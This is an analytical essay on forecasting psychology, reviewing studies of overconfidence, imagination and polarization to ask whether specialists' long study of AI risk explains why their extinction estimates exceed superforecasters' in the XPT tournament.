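In *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave eight clinical psychologists and 24 students the life story of a real young man in four instalments. After each instalment, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Each question had five options, so guessing would have scored 20%. The psychologists were no more accurate than the students. Participants changed fewer answers as they read on, from about 13 of the 25 after the second instalment to about eight after the last.

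Paul Slovic ran a similar test in 1973 with eight experienced handicappers, who predict horse races. Each forecast 40 past races using the 5 facts they had chosen as most useful, then their top 10, 20 and 40. With more facts, two became more accurate, three became less accurate and three stayed the same, but all eight became more confident.

*Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three studies with the same pattern. In one, described in The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011), people who knew college football well predicted games from team statistics, without knowing which teams were playing. They started with six statistics per team and received six more at a time.

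| Subject | Information | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical case | One to four instalments | 26% to 28% | 33% to 53% |
| Horse races | 5 to 40 facts | About 17% throughout | 19% to over 30% |
| College football | 6 to 30 statistics | 63% to 67% | 68% to 79% |

Tsai and her co-authors think people don't allow for how poorly they use extra information. The psychologist Art Markman, who wrote the blog's account, adds that having more ambiguous facts makes it easier to pick out the ones that fit a story.

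These results are a better argument against demanding 1,000 hours of study than against demanding ten. Slovic's handicappers chose the most useful facts first, so his experiment measured what the sixth to fortieth facts added to the first five. A superforecaster who had never encountered the main arguments for worrying about AI lacked the equivalent of those first five facts.

Extra knowledge can also make forecasts worse. *The illusion of knowledge* (2007) reports experiments in which people predicted basketball games from each team's record and the half-time score. Fans who also knew the team names were more confident but less accurate, because they relied less on the statistics. When they bet real money, they earned less but still believed the names had helped. *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* reports a similar effect when people thought about details of a game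 before predicting the winner. The details made relatively useless information easier to remember, so people gave it too much weight. Someone who spends months working out how an AI might seize a laboratory could make the same mistake when estimating how likely a takeover is.

But other studies found that more information helped. In a 1986 experiment, people gave ranges for uncertain quantities, and extra information made their predictions more accurate and reduced their overconfidence. *The role of actively open minded thinking* (2013) found that people who gathered more information before making an estimate did better, and that open-minded people gathered more. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) followed thousands of forecasters for three years. As news came in, their confidence and accuracy rose at about the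 same rate, and they were overconfident by only about three percentage points. However, their questions resolved soon enough for them to learn from their mistakes, which AI-risk specialists cannot do with extinction forecasts.

The football and horse-racing studies also do not explain why anyone would come to think extinction more likely. They show people growing surer of the answer they already favour. Someone who puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3% favours "no", so growing surer would move her estimate towards zero. To explain how study could raise a person's estimate from 1% to 20% without good reason, supporters of the conviction reply need a process that makes an unlikely event seem more likely.

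### How imagining an outcome makes it seem likelier

The psychologist Abraham Tesser found in the 1970s that merely thinking about something can make people's attitudes to it more extreme. In one experiment, people listened to a recording of a pleasant or an unpleasant partner. Those who then thought about the partner gave more extreme ratings than those who did a distracting task. In another, people's views on social issues tended to move further from neutral the longer they thought about them, even though they received no new information. The longest period of thinking was only a few minutes.

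Tesser later found, in a 1986 study with Murray Millar, that thinking about a subject could make people's views more moderate, rather than more extreme, if they saw it as having several unrelated aspects and hadn't committed themselves to a position. A specialist who has published a high estimate and built a career on it has made such a commitment. A superforecaster known for a low estimate may have made one too, though with less at stake.

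*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), by Derek Koehler, reviews experiments on how explaining or imagining an outcome affects people's judgment of its probability. In one of the best known, John Carroll asked people just before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. They became more likely to predict the victory they had imagined. Koehler argues that people who explain or imagine an outcome temporarily treat it as true, which biases how they look for and interpret evidence. Some of that bias remains when they judge how likely the outcome is. Explaining how the opposite might happen can undo much of the effect.

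Trying to imagine an outcome can also make it seem less likely if it is hard to picture. In a 1985 experiment, Steven Sherman and colleagues told students about a disease said to be spreading on their campus. Students who imagined having easily pictured symptoms, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who tried to imagine vague ones, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to. Several XPT teams dwelt on how hard it would be for an AI to reach every island and desert settlement. If they found this hard to picture, that difficulty may have lowered their estimates regardless of the real odds.

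Amos Tversky and Koehler put part of this into a formula in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description has a certain amount of support in a person's mind. For extinction, the judged probability is:

P(extinction) = support for extinction ÷ (support for extinction + support for survival)

Breaking an event into specific ways it could happen usually makes it seem more likely, because the list reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked. Tversky and Koehler asked students to estimate the percentage of deaths in the United States due to various causes. Students who judged "natural causes" as a whole gave 58%, while others' separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the estimate was 32% as a whole and 53% when the separate estimates were added up. The true figures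 at the time were about 92% natural and 8% unnatural, so listing specific causes made the estimates more accurate for natural deaths and less accurate for unnatural ones.

Suppose a forecaster's support for extinction is 1 and her support for survival is 99, so she gives extinction a 1% chance. If she studies a list of ways AI could kill everyone and her support for extinction triples, her estimate rises to 2.9%. If she instead studies a list of ways humanity could survive and her support for survival triples, her estimate falls to 0.34%. The choice of list alone could produce most of the gap between the XPT's two medians.

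Listing alternative routes to disaster tends to raise people's estimates of the risk, while splitting the argument into a chain of steps that must all come true, as Carlsmith's report does, may lower them. So the format in which people study the risk could affect their conclusion as much as the number of hours they spend.

Tetlock found that working through detailed scenarios can inflate even experienced forecasters' probabilities. In exercises described in *Expert Political Judgment*, he asked people to consider detailed scenarios for the future of Canada, including ways Quebec might secede. They raised their probabilities for so many of the futures that their estimates for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. The effect was strongest among the flexible, self-critical thinkers who had the best records in the rest of his research. Superforecasters resemble those thinkers,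 so spending weeks on detailed AI takeover scenarios might raise their estimates even if the scenarios were poor.

But superforecasters in the XPT received some of this treatment, since their teams wrote about several ways AI could kill huge numbers of people, and their median forecast did not rise. The teams also wrote about reasons people might survive, which may have cancelled the effect.

Other researchers have repeatedly found that people give the parts of an event a higher total probability than the whole. The weaker claim that merely mentioning examples raises an estimate has held up less well. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that listing typical examples of an event made little difference to its judged probability and that listing unusual ones could lower it. Most experiments on imagining outcomes predate the routine replication of psychology studies with large samples,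 so the exact size of the effects is uncertain.

### Whether mixed evidence drives people apart

*Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, describes a famous experiment on hardened beliefs. They recruited 48 students, half in favour of the death penalty and half against. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. Both groups thought the study on their own side was better done. Afterwards, supporters said they had become more supportive and opponents said they had become more opposed.

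The bias in how people rate evidence has held up well in later research, but the finding that their views move further apart has not. Lord and his colleagues asked students how much their views had changed, instead of comparing their ratings from before and after. When Arthur Miller and colleagues used both methods in 1993, many students reported becoming more extreme, but their ratings showed little change in that direction.

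Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock used much larger samples to test whether evidence against people's views strengthens those views in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020). They randomly assigned people to receive different evidence about gun control, the minimum wage or the death penalty. On average, people on both sides moved a little toward the evidence they received, even when it contradicted their views. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter corrected false political claims on 52 issues, with more than 10,000 participants, and did not find that corrections made people believe the claims more strongly.

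These results weaken the reply that long engagement produces conviction instead of accuracy. If specialists responded to contrary evidence by becoming more extreme, showing them good skeptical arguments would be useless or counterproductive. The better experiments suggest that such arguments should lower their estimates slightly. In the XPT and in FRI's 2023 debate, the worried side became less worried, although news and dropout may explain much of the change.

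Discussion among people who already agree can make their views more extreme. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had 63 residents of two Colorado cities, one liberal and one conservative, discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups from the same city. The liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative on all three issues, and views within each group became more alike. AI-risk specialists who work mainly with one another are in a similar position, as are superforecasters who discuss the subject mainly among themselves.

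FRI may have data that could test this for AI, because XPT participants first discussed the questions only within their own group. If discussion among like-minded people hardens views, the two groups' estimates should have diverged during that stage and converged once FRI merged the teams.

### Why the XPT's authors suspect a search for confirmation

Karger had hoped that debate in the XPT would bring the two groups closer together. In a 2025 paper on why it did not, Karger and colleagues consider two kinds of participant. The first weighs evidence about the distant future methodically and updates her forecast by Bayes' rule. Two such people who shared all their evidence and started from similar assumptions should have ended up closer together. The second has limited time and attention, and looks mainly for evidence that she is right. Fear of embarrassment limits this bias in her forecasts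 for next year, but much less in her forecasts for 2100.

The authors think their data fit the second kind of participant better. If strong believers in AI risk were simply following the evidence, they might also have made unusual forecasts for the next few years, but only their long-range forecasts, which nobody could check soon, were particularly extreme. They also overestimated how worried other people were, which would make sense if they had paid more attention to arguments on their own side.

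In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger offered a less damaging explanation of the short-range agreement. FRI had compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found little difference between their median short-run forecasts. Karger pointed out that the early part of an exponential curve is hard to distinguish from a flat line. Suppose one person expects a quantity to grow by 30% a year, and another expects it to gain 30% of its original size each year. Their forecasts are 1.69 and 1.6 times the original size after two years, but about 2,600 and 10 times after 30 years. Two people can therefore agree about the near future and disagree about the distant one without either trying to avoid embarrassment.

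People also often assume that others think as they do. In a 1977 experiment by Lee Ross and colleagues, students who agreed to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board guessed that 62% of others would agree too, while those who refused guessed that only 33% would. Someone with a high estimate of AI risk could therefore overestimate other people's figures without searching for confirming evidence. Skeptics should underestimate them for the same reason.

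Fear of embarrassment may not restrain skeptics either. If a superforecaster gives AI extinction by 2100 a one-in-a-million chance and it happens, nobody will be left to point out her error. If people are careless when feedback is distant, their estimates could be too low as well as too high.

Researchers could separate these explanations by asking two randomly chosen groups the same medium-range questions about AI and telling only one group that each person's score would be published. If worried participants gave less extreme forecasts when they expected a public score, that would support Karger and his co-authors. If expecting a public score made no difference, disagreement about long-run growth would be the more likely explanation.

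### What the best predictors of others' views believed

FRI measured how well people predicted one another's forecasts, or their "intersubjective accuracy", which is a rough way to check who understood the other participants. In a summary written with FRI, Hadshar compares the top-scoring fifth of each group with the whole group. The table gives their median estimates of AI risk by 2100.

| Group | Extinction, everyone | Extinction, best predictors | Catastrophe, everyone | Catastrophe, best predictors |
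|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% | 2.13% | 1.82% |
| Domain experts | 3% | 0.24% | 12% | 3% |

The experts who were best at predicting others' views gave an extinction risk less than three times that given by the superforecasters who were best at it, while the full groups' estimates differed by a factor of eight. These subgroups included only five experts and 16 superforecasters.

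The pattern was similar for extinction from any cause. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, superforecasters in the top fifth gave 0.4%, compared with 7% in the bottom fifth. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Clancy sees this as a reason to prefer the superforecasters' estimates, because people who can predict what others will say plausibly understand those others' arguments best.

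Hadshar cautions that superforecasters scored higher than experts overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a small community and have often discussed forecasts with one another, so they may have known their colleagues' habits without knowing more about AI.

Participants' tendency to assume others share their views could also produce some of the pattern. A participant who puts extinction at 30% and assumes others are nearly as worried will score badly, whether or not 30% is reasonable. But this tendency alone would favour people whose own estimates lay between the two groups' medians, since they would be close to both. The best predictors in both groups gave AI extinction less than 0.38%, which is below both medians, so something else must have contributed,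 though with so few people it might have been chance.

Before the tournament began, Karger, Tetlock and their colleagues had advised against relying too heavily on such scores. In their 2022 proposal, they recommended treating the scores as imperfect substitutes for real accuracy, and trusting them only where they demonstrably reduce noise or bias, or help predict what happens. They had designed the method for teams of highly accurate forecasters who predict one another's answers. Hadshar reports evidence that the scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether they do for questions about 2100.

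Clancy gives another reason to prefer the superforecasters. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance that a natural event such as an asteroid strike would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01%. Reading about AI cannot have taught the worried group that asteroids are more dangerous, so Clancy suspects that they are pessimistic in general and that pessimism draws people into studying catastrophes. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement similarly suggested that anxious people may start out with a stronger sense that the world is dangerous.

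If Clancy is right, the worried participants' figures may be too high, but long engagement is not the cause, because they would have been pessimistic before they studied AI. The asteroid figures could also reflect how people use small numbers. Someone who writes 0.1% to mean "almost certainly not" will look ten times as worried about every unlikely risk as someone who writes 0.01% to mean the same thing.

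### From hours in a laboratory to years of study

Most of these experiments lasted minutes or hours, and none followed anyone through years of work on a subject. Years of work could strengthen the effects, since a specialist has more time to rehearse the same scenarios, and more of her income and friendships may depend on her view. But unlike a student who read two invented studies of the death penalty, she also has time to hear objections, find mistakes and watch how real AI systems behave.

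The closest evidence to a laboratory result on AI risk itself comes from the Harvard event with Nate Soares. People were more confident in their estimates afterward, especially newcomers. That fits the football studies, but some newcomers may have learned something relevant that justified their added confidence.

It is also hard to tell from how someone treats evidence whether their belief is well supported or just entrenched. The forum post *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, by a researcher who spent several years studying bias in intelligence analysis, argues that several partly rational habits contribute to confirmation bias, including judging new evidence in light of earlier beliefs. A chemist who hears that someone has turned lead into gold in a kitchen will rightly look for the mistake. A specialist who is worried about AI will examine a reassuring paper in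 the same way, whether the reasons for the worry are good or bad.

Skeptics could also become surer without becoming more accurate. A superforecaster who spends 80 hours explaining why regulation will work, why progress will slow and why remote islanders would survive is doing what Koehler's subjects did, but for the outcome of human survival. FRI's skeptics spent much of their extra time this way. Their median barely moved, so there is no sign that the work lowered their estimates, but FRI did not measure whether they became harder to persuade.

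The members of the concerned group had studied AI risk for longer, yet one of them halved an estimate within eight weeks. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that long engagement makes people's estimates rigid. But that person was responding to news about policy, and an expert who lowers an estimate because politicians have started to listen may still be just as convinced by the argument that AI is dangerous.
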